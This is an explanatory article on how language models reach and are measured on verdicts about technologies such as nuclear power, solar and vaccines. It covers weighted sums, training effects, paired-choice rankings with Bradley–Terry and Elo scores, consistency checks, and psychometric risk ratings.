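# How language models judge the benefits and harms of technologies

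## What a language model's verdict on a technology contains

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them questions that evidence alone cannot settle, such as "Is nuclear power or solar power better for society?" If the model picks one, its pick is a verdict, meaning an overall judgement that a technology is good or bad for society, or better or worse than another. Some models decline to pick, partly because their developers have rules about giving opinions. Researchers now collect such verdicts, compare them with people's opinions and test how easily they change. Each verdict combines claims about what a technology does with a view of what matters, and readers cannot easily see how the two are combined.

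### Estimates, value weights and the sum

Part of the nuclear question is factual. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* calculates death rates for a town of 150,000 people in the European Union, which uses about one terawatt-hour of electricity a year. Coal would kill about 25 people a year through accidents and air pollution. Nuclear power would kill one person every 33 years, and solar power one every 50. Solar looks slightly safer, but the uncertainties probably overlap, and the article calls comparisons between sources with such low death rates misguided. Even a death rate depends on decisions about what to count. Hydropower has caused 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour since 1965, or 0.04 without the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam.

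A model could get every one of these numbers right and still have no answer. Reactors leave long-lived waste and solar farms take up land, and no measurement fixes how much a hectare counts against a tonne of waste or a small chance of disaster. That takes a value weight: how much one kind of effect counts in the verdict. The simplest way to combine estimates and weights is a weighted sum:

V(t) = Σₖ wₖ · xₖ(t)

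Here t is a technology, and k indexes the dimensions of its social impact, meaning its effects on people and society. xₖ(t) is the technology's estimated effect on dimension k, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm, and wₖ is the value weight of that dimension. V(t) is the weighted total, and the technology with the higher total ranks higher.

Take two dimensions, health benefit and accident risk, and some invented scores with no data behind them.

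| | Health benefit | Accident risk | Total with equal weights | Total if risk counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 6 | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Solar | 4 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

With equal weights, solar scores 3 and nuclear scores 2. If risk counts half as much, nuclear leads by 4 to 3.5 with the same factual estimates. Nuclear overtakes solar when the weight on risk falls below two thirds of the weight on health, because at two thirds nuclear's two extra points of benefit exactly offset its three extra points of risk.

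A change of estimate can produce the same switch. If the weights stay equal but the estimate of nuclear's accident risk drops from 4 to 2, nuclear wins by 4 to 3. So the answer "nuclear" alone does not show whether the language model gives accidents little weight or rates reactors as safe. A statistical tool called the Bradley–Terry model can turn many paired choices, in which the language model must pick between two options, into scores. These scores give a steadier measure of the total but do not separate it into its parts.

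Energy analysts did this calculation with real data long before people could ask a chatbot. In *Sustainability of Electricity Supply Technologies under German Conditions*, Hirschberg, Dones and colleagues (2004) scored eight ways of generating electricity on 18 indicators. On each indicator, the best option got 100 points, the worst got 0 and the rest fell in between. Hydropower and wind scored highest when the team gave equal weight to economy, environment and society, followed by nuclear power and natural gas. When the team counted only health, environmental effects and production cost, nuclear came first and solar panels last. The method is still sound, but the costs are two decades out of date, especially for solar.

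The German study also shows that the choice of measure partly decides which technology comes out best, before anyone sets a weight. It measures accident risk in two ways. Nuclear did better than hard coal, oil and natural gas on expected deaths per unit of electricity. But it was the worst of the eight technologies on the largest credible death toll from one accident, which the team put at 50,000, more than ten times the figure for any other.

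An option's score also depends on which other options are on the list. Wind power cost 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and gets about 88 points out of 100, because solar, at 60 cents, set the bottom of the scale. If solar is removed, wind becomes the most expensive option and gets 0 points, even though its price hasn't changed.

A later European project took its weights from stakeholders. *Measuring Sustainability of Electricity Supply Technologies*, by Hirschberg, Schenler and colleagues, describes 36 indicators for 26 technologies as they might look in 2050, in four countries. Nuclear options ranked first under a profile that weighted the three dimensions equally and stressed climate, ecosystems, measured risk and affordable bills. They ranked lower under a profile that stressed radioactive waste, land contamination, terrorism and perceived risk. Renewables ranked well under most profiles, so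 some verdicts depend much less on the weights than others.

The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) cautions that in a weighted sum, good performance on some criteria can make up for poor performance on others. A weighted sum therefore does not describe the reasoning of a person who would reject any technology that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Analysts can partly accommodate such a person by first setting a minimum that every option must meet. The formula also only describes a language model's answer, and the model need not carry out any such calculation.

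The same guide separates two jobs. Subject experts assess how each option performs, using objective evidence as far as possible, and should not express preferences in that role. The people with a stake in the decision supply the preferences. A language model does both jobs in one reply, often in one sentence, without distinguishing between them.

### Where an answer comes from

Developers first train a model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns facts about reactors and solar panels, along with the arguments people have had about them. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how probable it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%. In 18% of their explanations, the models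 referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the figure is plausibly an average of what people have written, shaped somewhat by later training. This figure is an estimate of risk, while a verdict on whether AI is good for society also depends on how much weight a model gives to extinction. Two models could both put the risk at 10% and still reach different verdicts if one gave extinction ten times as much weight, because that difference would outweigh almost everything else in the sum.

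A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions with good answers. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjust the model to favour answers like the better one. Both stages teach general habits, such as when to take a side, when to stay neutral and which considerations to bring up, so they can affect what a model says about nuclear power even if no training example mentions it.

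Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four open models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, using 550 questions that call for a judgement rather than a factual answer. Most of the change in the models' stances happened early in supervised fine-tuning. When the team trained one Llama model on real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within about the first tenth of the training steps. When they trained the same model on a synthetic set of instructions, it barely became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Preference optimisation then changed little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. It did shift stances when the team built pairs of answers that differed in values.

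The balance of opinion in the training answers also matters, and models can exaggerate it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on answers to survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, varying one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models' direct answers were more lopsided than the data, so a model trained on answers that followed one group 70% of the time sided with that group more often than that. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the exaggeration, as did applying the training methods in certain orders. On questions outside the training data, the models still shifted towards the majority group, but less.

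Both teams worked with models far smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, and neither set out to study verdicts on technologies. The same mechanisms seem likely to operate when the leading chatbots give such verdicts, but these experiments don't show how strongly.

After training, the system prompt can also affect a model's verdict. It contains the instructions that a service's operator places before the user's message. A power company and an environmental charity could run the same model under different instructions, and their users might get different verdicts. Researchers also write system prompts. In *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025) wanted answers on a fixed scale from five models, so they told the models not to explain themselves and never to use words such as "cannot", "unfortunately" or "however". Kauk used no system prompt. The prompt,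 answer format and settings make up the elicitation, the procedure used to obtain a judgement from a model. The answer depends on this procedure as well as on the model.

The last ingredient is chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model picks nuclear over solar 60% of the time. Someone who asks once has a 40% chance of getting solar. Asking five times in separate conversations and taking the majority answer still gives solar in nearly a third of cases. With a hundred tries, the chance of a solar majority falls below 2%.

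In Kauk's data, each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offers. The reliability of a single run was 0.54, which means that only about half of the variation in the answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest came from chance. The mean of five runs had a reliability of 0.85. This gain is what a standard formula predicts, in which the mean of n answers has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) if one answer has reliability r. The models also gave very similar answers to this question, which lowered the reliability because the real differences between them were small relative to the noise. A single answer might be more reliable on a question that divides models more sharply.

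A single answer, such as a screenshot of a chatbot choosing solar, is therefore weak evidence. Repeating the question addresses only the randomness in the answers. A hundred runs with the same slanted wording can agree almost perfectly and still give a verdict that neutral wording would reverse.

### Who relies on the answers

Language models have a very large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Alphabet figures reported in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two groups overlap, and most of their questions have nothing to do with the merits of nuclear power. But when a few models answer this many people, even a slight lean in one model reaches a wide public.

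Some of the questions people ask chatbots lead directly to decisions, such as what to invest in, what to study and which jobs to pursue. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, put such open questions to 11 models. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of recommendations, but in only 41% of those about investment. There is no accepted standard for how often AI should appear, so the percentages alone do not establish a bias. They do mean that someone who asks for career or business ideas will probably hear about AI without bringing it up.

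Organisations also use models to draft policy, plan strategy and write sustainability reports, according to Bush and colleagues. In a small planning exercise in their study, each model divided a budget of one million between a greener supply chain and AI for advertising. All five models favoured the supply chain, but the average amount ranged from 541,000 with DeepSeek to 727,500 with LLaMA. A firm that followed the advice would therefore have moved 186,500 from one project to the other by switching between those two models. Newer models have since replaced all five and may split the money differently, but a firm would still have no reason to expect any two of them to agree.

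The studies by Kauk, by Trabelsi and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues all concern AI, as do most published measurements of how language models judge technologies. Evidence on nuclear power, social media and other technologies is thin. It is also hard to generalise from AI, because the companies that train the models sell it. A model that favours AI in its advice may not show a comparable preference when the choice is between a nuclear reactor and a solar farm.

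## Choosing the question and turning paired choices into a ranking

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model ranks thirty technologies, such as vaccines, nuclear reactors and social media. The researcher must first decide which technologies to include, what "better" means and what form the answers should take. Each decision can change which technology comes first, even if the model stays the same.

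### What goes on the list

A list can name broad technologies, such as "nuclear technology", or specific uses, such as "nuclear reactors for electricity". The broad label covers power stations, cancer treatment and bombs, and a model's answer doesn't show how much weight it gave each. Two models could agree about both power stations and bombs but disagree about nuclear technology because one gave more weight to bombs. Answers about "artificial intelligence" are even harder to interpret because the label covers spam filters, chatbots, software that picks military targets and systems nobody has built yet.

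In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues argue for asking about concrete uses of AI, because discussions of general-purpose AI tend to produce rules too vague to apply. They surveyed 295 members of the public in the United States, 86% of whom said that something like today's chatbots should exist. Each participant then judged one application of their own choosing. The verdicts varied by area, with participants rejecting 28% of the applications that affect work, compared with 17% of all applications.

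Answers to specific questions still reflect general attitudes. Among participants who rejected their own application, 55% also said that the chatbot-like technology should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants. Averaging verdicts on separate uses also doesn't give a verdict on the whole technology, because the average depends on which uses are listed. AI would look good on average in a list of ten medical uses and one military use, and bad if the mix were reversed.

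Researchers need to decide separately whether to include weapons. Leaving them out limits the ranking to civilian technologies and omits some of the largest effects that technology has had. Including "nuclear weapons" as a separate entry makes it clearer that "nuclear power" means reactors. But it also introduces a dispute about whether nuclear weapons have prevented wars, and some models may refuse to compare a weapon with anything else.

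### Better by what standard

"Which has helped people more?" could refer to gross benefit or net benefit. Suppose cars do 10 units of good and 8 of harm, while bicycles do 4 of good and 1 of harm. Cars then have the greater gross benefit, 10 to 4, but bicycles have the greater net benefit, 3 to 2.

The time horizon can matter just as much. One historical argument is that the largest technological changes harmed most of the people who lived through them and benefited later generations. Farming produced more food, but on this account it also brought thousands of years of worse health and shorter lives. Industry made goods cheaper, but death rates rose in Britain's crowded, polluted towns in the mid-nineteenth century. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control are exceptions, because they helped people almost at once.

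The argument is open to dispute. Large towns had been deadly since Roman times and children had long worked, so some of the misery of the factory age was not new. Electricity and the telephone spread with much less damage. But if the argument is even partly right, factory production could rank near the bottom of a list based on its first fifty years and near the top of one based on three hundred.

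Part of that dispute concerns the baseline, the situation a technology is judged against. In the town of 150,000 people from the previous section, nuclear power saves about 25 lives a year if it replaces coal, and none if it replaces solar panels. If a question doesn't specify a baseline, the model may use different ones for different technologies. For example, it could judge electricity against candlelight and social media against an evening with friends.

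Mun and colleagues included the baseline in their survey. Participants described in their own words who their application could benefit and who it could harm, and rated the size of each effect on an eight-point scale. They then imagined that the application was never developed or was banned, and described and rated the harms and benefits in that case. They were asked whether it should be developed only after these steps.

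Verdicts were most strongly linked to the answers about a world without the application. In a regression on all the ratings, the harms of not developing an application had the strongest link with a verdict in favour of it (a coefficient of 0.27), and the benefits of not developing it had the strongest link with a verdict against it (−0.20). These are correlations, and someone who already likes AI may rate the loss of an application as serious for that reason. The overlap between general and specific attitudes suggests that some participants did.

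Two participants who considered AI-assisted transport illustrate the contrast. Both said that some people would have more trouble getting around without it. The supporter stressed the independence those people would miss, and the opponent stressed the jobs human workers would keep.

People may not think of such effects unless a question asks for them. About 17% of participants' answers said that not developing the application would do no harm, while fewer than 4% said the same about developing it. Mun and colleagues suggest that the harms of not having an application may be harder to imagine. Answers also vary with the kind of harm the question asks about. Physical harms came up in 30% of the answers about technical failure but in only 17% of those about misuse, so if a prompt asks only for "harms", the mix of harms in the answers depends on which kind each respondent considers.

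A researcher could put the same questions to a language model, or specify the criterion in one long sentence: "Counting benefits and harms to everyone over the next fifty years, which of these would improve people's lives more, compared with a world that had to manage without it?" Two models' answers to that question are easier to compare than their answers to "Which is better?" But the more effects the researcher tells the model to count, the less its answer shows about which effects it would have counted by itself.

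### Four forms of answer

The same list and criterion can go into four kinds of question, which differ greatly in cost.

| Format | Example | Prompts for 30 technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | "How good or bad is nuclear power for society, from 1 to 7?" | 30 |
| Full ranked list | "Rank these 30 technologies from best to worst for society." | 1 |
| Paired choice | "Which is better for society, nuclear power or social media?" | 435, or 870 in both orders |
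| Free text | "Is nuclear power good for society?" | 30 |

A single rating has a midpoint, so it can show that a model judges a technology harmful overall. But a model can rate most of the list 5 or 6, which leaves many technologies tied. Because each rating comes from a separate conversation, a 6 for vaccines may not mean the same as a 6 for bicycles.

Asking the model for a full ranked list removes the ties in one reply. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) needed language models to rank households by their need for housing support, but they avoided this format because it tends to give unreliable orderings. A single list also hides any inconsistency in the model's judgments, because the model places each technology only once.

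With paired choices, the model makes hundreds of comparisons, and each technology appears in many of them. Each choice is also simpler than sorting thirty items. The drawbacks are the cost of the extra prompts and the lack of a zero point separating benefit from harm. On a list of only weapons, one weapon would still rank first. Adding an option such as "no change to society" can partly fix this, because a technology that loses to it counts as harmful on balance.

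Free text comes closest to an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, and it preserves conditions, such as "good, if the waste is stored safely", that a number or a forced choice leaves out. But someone has to turn the text into data. In Mun and colleagues' *Particip-AI* survey, three researchers read about a quarter of the answers and worked out categories, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, sorted the rest. For the kinds of benefit and harm, agreement between GPT-4 and the researchers ranged from 0.51 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. At that level of agreement, a small difference between two sets of answers could come from errors in the sorting.

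### From choices to scores

Paired choices produce a table of wins and losses. The Bradley–Terry model turns this table into a ranking by assuming that each technology i has a score sᵢ, and that the scores fix the chance of each result:

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Here exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Dividing the chance that i wins by the chance that j wins cancels the shared denominator and leaves odds of exp(sᵢ − sⱼ). The gap between two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds:

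sᵢ − sⱼ = ln [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)]

If a model chooses vaccines over smartphones in 80% of their pairings, the odds are 4 to 1, and vaccines lead by ln 4 = 1.386. Researchers often convert such scores to the Elo scale familiar from chess:

Elo = 1500 + 400 · s / ln 10

A lead of 1.386 becomes 400 × 1.386 / ln 10, or about 241 points. Dividing by ln 10 makes a lead of 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1.

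The 1500 is a convention. Only gaps between scores affect the odds, so a researcher can add the same constant to every score, and usually picks the one that makes the average 1500. Adding an option that scores far below the others therefore raises all the other scores. Suppose ten civilian technologies average 1500, and the researcher adds nuclear weapons with a score s that is 4 below that average. Each of the ten gains 63 points, even though the model's preferences among them are unchanged. This means Elo scores from different lists are not comparable, but gaps within a list are.

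The formula can also be tested. Suppose the model chooses vaccines over smartphones 80% of the time and smartphones over social media 80% of the time, which are odds of 4 to 1 in each case. Under the formula, these odds multiply, so the model should choose vaccines over social media at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, no set of three scores can reproduce its answers.

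Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With these scores, each technology's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so if every pair meets equally often, the ranking is the same as a simple count of wins. The scores also show the distances between ranks. The formula is more useful when some pairs are missing, because a win over vaccines raises a technology's score more than a win over social media does.

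A lead of 241 points means that the model chooses the higher-scoring option four times as often as the other, not that it judges that option four times as good. A model might barely prefer vaccines to the other options and still choose them every time. Maximum likelihood would then raise the score for vaccines without limit, so the analyst would have to penalise extreme scores to get a finite number.

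A model's choice can also depend on which option comes first in the prompt, an order effect that researchers have measured in many models. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and pool the answers. If a model always picks the first option, vaccines and bicycles each win once when compared in both orders. The same happens with every other pair, so all thirty technologies end up with a score of 1500. A model that answered at random would get the same scores on average, so readers can't tell from the pooled scores which of the two a model is doing.

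An extra term in the formula tells the two apart. When i comes first,

ln [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = sᵢ − sⱼ + d

and when j comes first, the last term is −d. For the coin-tosser, d is about 0. For the model that always picks the first option, d grows without limit.

Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose a model chooses nuclear power over solar 90% of the time when nuclear comes first, and 40% of the time when solar does. The logarithms of the odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is nuclear's lead, and half their difference, 1.30, is the order term d, so position affects this choice more than the technologies do. Pooling the two orders would give nuclear 65% of the choices and a lead of 108 Elo points, compared with 156 from the formula that includes d. Asking in both orders stops an order effect from favouring either side, but the pooled scores are still too close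 together.

The same method can also account for other distortions. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* ranks 3,302 values using a Bradley–Terry fit that includes a term for questions whose wording favours one of the two values.

Rank Centrality also turns choices into scores, and Pokharel and colleagues used it for their households. It uses a random walk among the technologies. At each step, the walk picks another technology at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of pairings between the two that the other one won. Over time the walk moves towards winners, and the share of time it spends on each technology is that technology's score. If vaccines and smartphones are the only options and vaccines win 80% of the pairings, the walk spends 80% of its time on vaccines, which gives the same odds of 4 to 1. With more options, the shares are proportional to exp(s) whenever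 the Bradley–Terry formula holds.

Neither method needs every pair. Thirty technologies make 435 pairs, few enough to compare them all, but 700 specific uses would make 244,650. In theory, the number of comparisons that Rank Centrality needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the list. Pokharel and colleagues asked about a random 40% of their pairs, which was well above the theoretical minimum.

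### The AI Values Dashboard

The *AI Values Dashboard*, a website from the American research non-profit Center for AI Safety, uses language models' choices between pairs of items to rank people, companies, countries, sports and Pokémon (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can inspect the complete design. The site does not rank technologies, although visitors can propose new groups. The method follows Utility Engineering, a 2025 framework for finding values in patterns of choices, and would need few changes to rank technologies.

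Each conversation begins with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." On the company board, the prompt then presents two companies and one of three questions: which company the model would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome more, or which one it trusts more "to be a force for good in the world". The model gives a brief reason and then picks A or B. The country board uses two such questions and the people board uses four, including "Who do you care about more?"

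The centre asks about every pair twice, once in each order, with the models' extended reasoning turned off. Software extracts the choice from each reply and drops refusals and unreadable answers. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model and converts the scores to Elo with the formula above. The main boards compare Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, some of which already have successors.

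The company board cannot replace a technology board. A model might rate AI favorably but a particular AI firm unfavorably because of how the firm behaves, or the reverse. The question about growing influence would also need care, because it is about having more of a technology. Electricity has probably done more good than almost any other technology, but in a country where every home already has it, more vaccines might do more good than more electricity. A model could therefore rank electricity first for its benefits so far and tenth for its growing influence without contradiction.

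With one run per order, each pair yields only two answers to each question, but every technology is compared with every other. In a ranking of thirty technologies, each would therefore appear in 58 answers per question. If the comparisons were close and the answers independent, the gap between two technologies would have a standard error of about 63 Elo points, so a lead of less than about 125 points could easily be chance. Ten independent runs per order would lower that threshold to about 40. One run per order is therefore enough to separate vaccines from social media if the model strongly prefers one of them, but too little to determine the order of technologies with similar scores.

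Dropping refusals is riskier for technologies than for sports. Suppose a model compares weapons with each other but refuses to compare any weapon with a civilian technology. Its answers then give no information about how weapons rank relative to civilian technologies, so the position the software gives them is arbitrary. If the model refuses most but not all of these comparisons, the weapons' scores depend on a few unusual pairs. Publishing each technology's refusal rate next to its score would show readers where this has happened.

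The centre's result files also use the label "tie" for both refusals and choices that flip with the order of the options. A refusal may reflect only a developer's rule, while a flip suggests a weak preference or a strong order effect. The files also list the winner in each order, and those entries are the right starting point for fitting an order term.

Turning off extended reasoning makes thousands of comparisons cheaper, but it means measuring quick answers. Reasoning made answers less lopsided in experiments by Liu and colleagues, and the brief reason that the centre asks for may have some of the same effect. Even so, a user who leaves extended reasoning on could get a different choice from the one on the board.

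### Circular choices

Software will produce a ranking from any set of choices, even random ones. One way to check whether the ranking is trustworthy is to look for circular triads, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking can fit all three choices. The weighted sum from the previous section can't produce a circular triad, because it gives each technology a single total. If A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's.

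Some circular triads come from chance or order effects. Others may arise because the model weighs values differently from pair to pair. A model might choose reactors over solar panels because reactors run at night, solar panels over smartphones because solar panels help the climate, and smartphones over reactors because reactors can melt down. Each reason is sensible, but the model has used three different criteria. This is more likely when the question is vague.

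Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use circular triads to judge whether a model's choices can support a ranking. The count needs no search through every triple. If three choices do not form a circle, exactly one of the three options beats both others. So for each technology, one counts the pairs that can be made from the technologies it beat, and adds up the results. That total is the number of orderly triples, and the remaining triples are circular. With n technologies, of which technology i wins aᵢ pairings, the number of circular triads is

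T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised to test the reliability of judges, compares T with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − T / Tₘₐₓ

Tₘₐₓ is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means no circular triads, and 0 means as many as possible.

Suppose vaccines beat all four rivals, solar panels and nuclear power win two pairings each, and smartphones and social media win one each. Five technologies make ten triples. In an orderly triple, one technology beats the other two. Vaccines do this in six triples, and solar panels and nuclear power in one each, which makes eight. The remaining two are circular triads. The maximum is five, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Both circular triads are among the four technologies other than vaccines, so vaccines' first place is secure,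 but the coefficient alone does not show this.

A coefficient of 0.6 is stronger evidence of consistency for a long list than for a short one. If the choices were random, the three comparisons among any three technologies could come out in eight equally likely ways, two of them circular, so a quarter of all triples would be circular on average. With five technologies, that gives an average coefficient of 0.5, so 0.6 is hardly better than chance. With thirty, the average is about 0.09, so 0.6 would be strong evidence of some underlying order.

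A high coefficient doesn't guarantee the same ranking across runs. A model that put the list in a random order at the start of each run and answered every pair according to that order would produce no circular triads, but its ranking would change from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues also compare the rankings from separate runs using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

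They tested three small open models, versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with seven or eight billion parameters. The models compared households needing housing support in St. Louis, using three datasets, and emergency department patients, using a fourth. Llama had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets. Qwen had the most stable rankings between runs on all four, even though its coefficient was the lowest on three of them. Someone using only one of these measures to pick a model would therefore have made a different choice depending on which measure they used. The scores may not carry over to the leading chatbots, which are far larger, or to choices between technologies, which differ from choices between patients, but the reason for using both measures still applies.

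A ranking can be stable despite circular choices because it averages over many comparisons. In the team's simulations, choices with a coefficient of 0.5 gave rankings that agreed between runs at a τ of about 0.55 with 20 options and 0.79 with 100. Agreement was higher with 100 options because each option took part in more pairings. This suggests that a researcher needs more comparisons if the coefficient is high but the ranking changes between runs. If the coefficient is low, more comparisons may only produce a steadier average of contradictory answers, and the question probably needs revising.

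The team also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they drew larger samples from each dataset, but fell towards zero as their simulated Bradley–Terry lists grew. They take the contrast as a sign that real choices behave differently from the formula, which is doubtful because the samples and the simulated lists grew in different ways. A random sample from a list has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full list, whatever process produced the choices. The simulated lists grew by adding options ever further from the rest, which are easy to tell apart. For planning, a trial with thirty randomly chosen options, or 435 comparisons, can still show roughly how circular the choices on a much longer list will be.

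Neither measure can detect a bias that never varies, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. If the model that always picks the first option is always shown the two technologies in alphabetical order, bicycles beat cars, cars beat vaccines and bicycles beat vaccines. There are no circular triads, every run gives the same ranking, and both measures equal 1. The researcher can discover that the ranking is merely alphabetical only by asking again with the options reversed.

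## Rating technologies on scales and comparing the answers with people's

Unlike paired choices, a rating scale with a midpoint can show whether a language model judges a technology harmful overall. Psychologists have used such scales since the 1970s to study how people judge technologies, so researchers can reuse both the questions and the human answers.

### How people rate risk and benefit

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable for each. Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to find out which risks a society accepts in return for which benefits, but this team asked people directly. Participants generally found current risks too high.

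Researchers call this the psychometric study of risk. It also covers qualities of a risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. These qualities help explain why nuclear power often feels less safe than driving, although car crashes kill far more people.

Later work found that ratings of risk and benefit usually move in opposite directions. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) traces this inverse relation to a 1994 study by Alhakami and Slovic, and describes it as a consistent pattern in research on gene technology, genetically modified food, nuclear energy and other subjects.

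The 1978 study found little systematic relation between the two ratings across its 30 items. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because the ratings can be correlated in two ways. A correlation across technologies shows whether those with high average risk ratings have low average benefit ratings. A correlation across people shows whether those who consider pesticides especially risky, for example, also consider them less useful. The correlation across people can be strongly negative even if the one across technologies is zero.

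Dangerous technologies that stay in use should tend to be useful, because societies have little reason to keep one that is both dangerous and useless. When technologies rated as riskier are still rated as less beneficial, a likely reason is that a general liking or dislike affects both ratings. A person who dislikes nuclear power, for example, may overestimate its accidents and underestimate its electricity. In that case the person's overall verdict partly shapes the estimates, whereas the weighted sum in the first section derives the verdict from the estimates.

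### Putting the questionnaire to a language model

*Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices* (2015) adapted the 1978 task in a way that would also suit language models. Participants gave numbers for the gross risk and gross benefit of one new technology and four familiar ones: handguns, motorcycles, lawnmowers and electricity. The researchers randomised whether risk or benefit came first. The familiar items show how each respondent uses the numbers, so a risk rating of 5 for social media is easier to interpret if the same respondent gave lawnmowers 2 and handguns 7.

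With a model, a researcher can ask about risk and benefit in separate conversations, so that the first answer cannot affect the second. The researcher also needs to repeat each question, reversing the scale half the time. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites evidence that models' answers to political surveys can become statistically random after a correction for the position of the options.

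Suppose a model's average ratings on a seven-point scale came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 2 | 7 |
| Solar panels | 3 | 5 |
| Gene editing | 4 | 6 |
| Social media | 5 | 3 |
| Nuclear power | 6 | 4 |

The correlation between risk R and benefit B is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Bᵢ − B̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Bᵢ − B̄)²]

where R̄ and B̄ are the averages, here 4 and 5. The top of the fraction is −8 and both sums under the root are 10, so r = −0.8, a strong inverse relation across technologies. Calculating the correlation across respondents is harder. A hundred runs of one model resemble one person answering a hundred times, so the researcher would need many different models, and models trained on similar text are less independent than strangers.

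A correlation of −0.8 might reflect the facts about these five technologies. A researcher could test this by adding information about only the benefits or only the risks. For example, the prompt could describe a new reactor that produces electricity at half the price of the old one and has the same safety record. If the model then rates the accident risk lower, the information about price has probably made its overall judgement more favourable, and this has affected its risk rating.

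A third rating, of overall value, makes it possible to estimate value weights. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person saw 15 of the 71 scenarios and rated their likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. A regression can then fit

value = a + b · benefit − c · risk

and the ratio c/b shows how much a point of risk counts compared with a point of benefit. This is an implicit value, because it comes from the pattern of answers and no respondent has to state it. The experts expected lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, and they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups therefore differed in their estimates and in their weights.

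A researcher could have a model rate all 71 scenarios and compare its ratio with those of the two groups. But the ratio is harder to measure when benefit and risk are inversely related, because they rarely vary separately. If they correlate at −0.8, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times what it would be with no correlation, so the researcher would need nearly three times as many scenarios to get the same precision.

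### Predicting people's ratings from text

Some research on risk perception instead uses language models to predict what people will say. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. Software calculates them from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected human ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. People rated how risky each one was and also placed it on nine psychometric scales, such as voluntary to involuntary and calm to dread. The team then fitted a formula that predicts the average risk rating of source i from the numbers eᵢⱼ in its embedding:

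riskᵢ ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · eᵢⱼ

They repeatedly fitted the coefficients β on some of the sources and tested the predictions on the rest.

| Information used for the prediction | Variance in risk ratings explained |
|---|---|
| BERT, a text model that takes context into account | 67.7% |
| Word2Vec, an older set of text embeddings | 71.8% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
| Free associations and GloVe, another set of text embeddings | 79.4% |
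| Nine psychometric scales | 81.8% |
| Nine psychometric scales and free associations | 91.0% |

The free associations, which are the words that come to people's minds when they read a cue word, predicted risk ratings better than any single set of text embeddings, although the embeddings used about 100,000 times as much data. Adding the associations to the nine psychometric scales explained another 9.2 percentage points of the variance in risk ratings, so the associations contain information about perceived risk that the scales don't.

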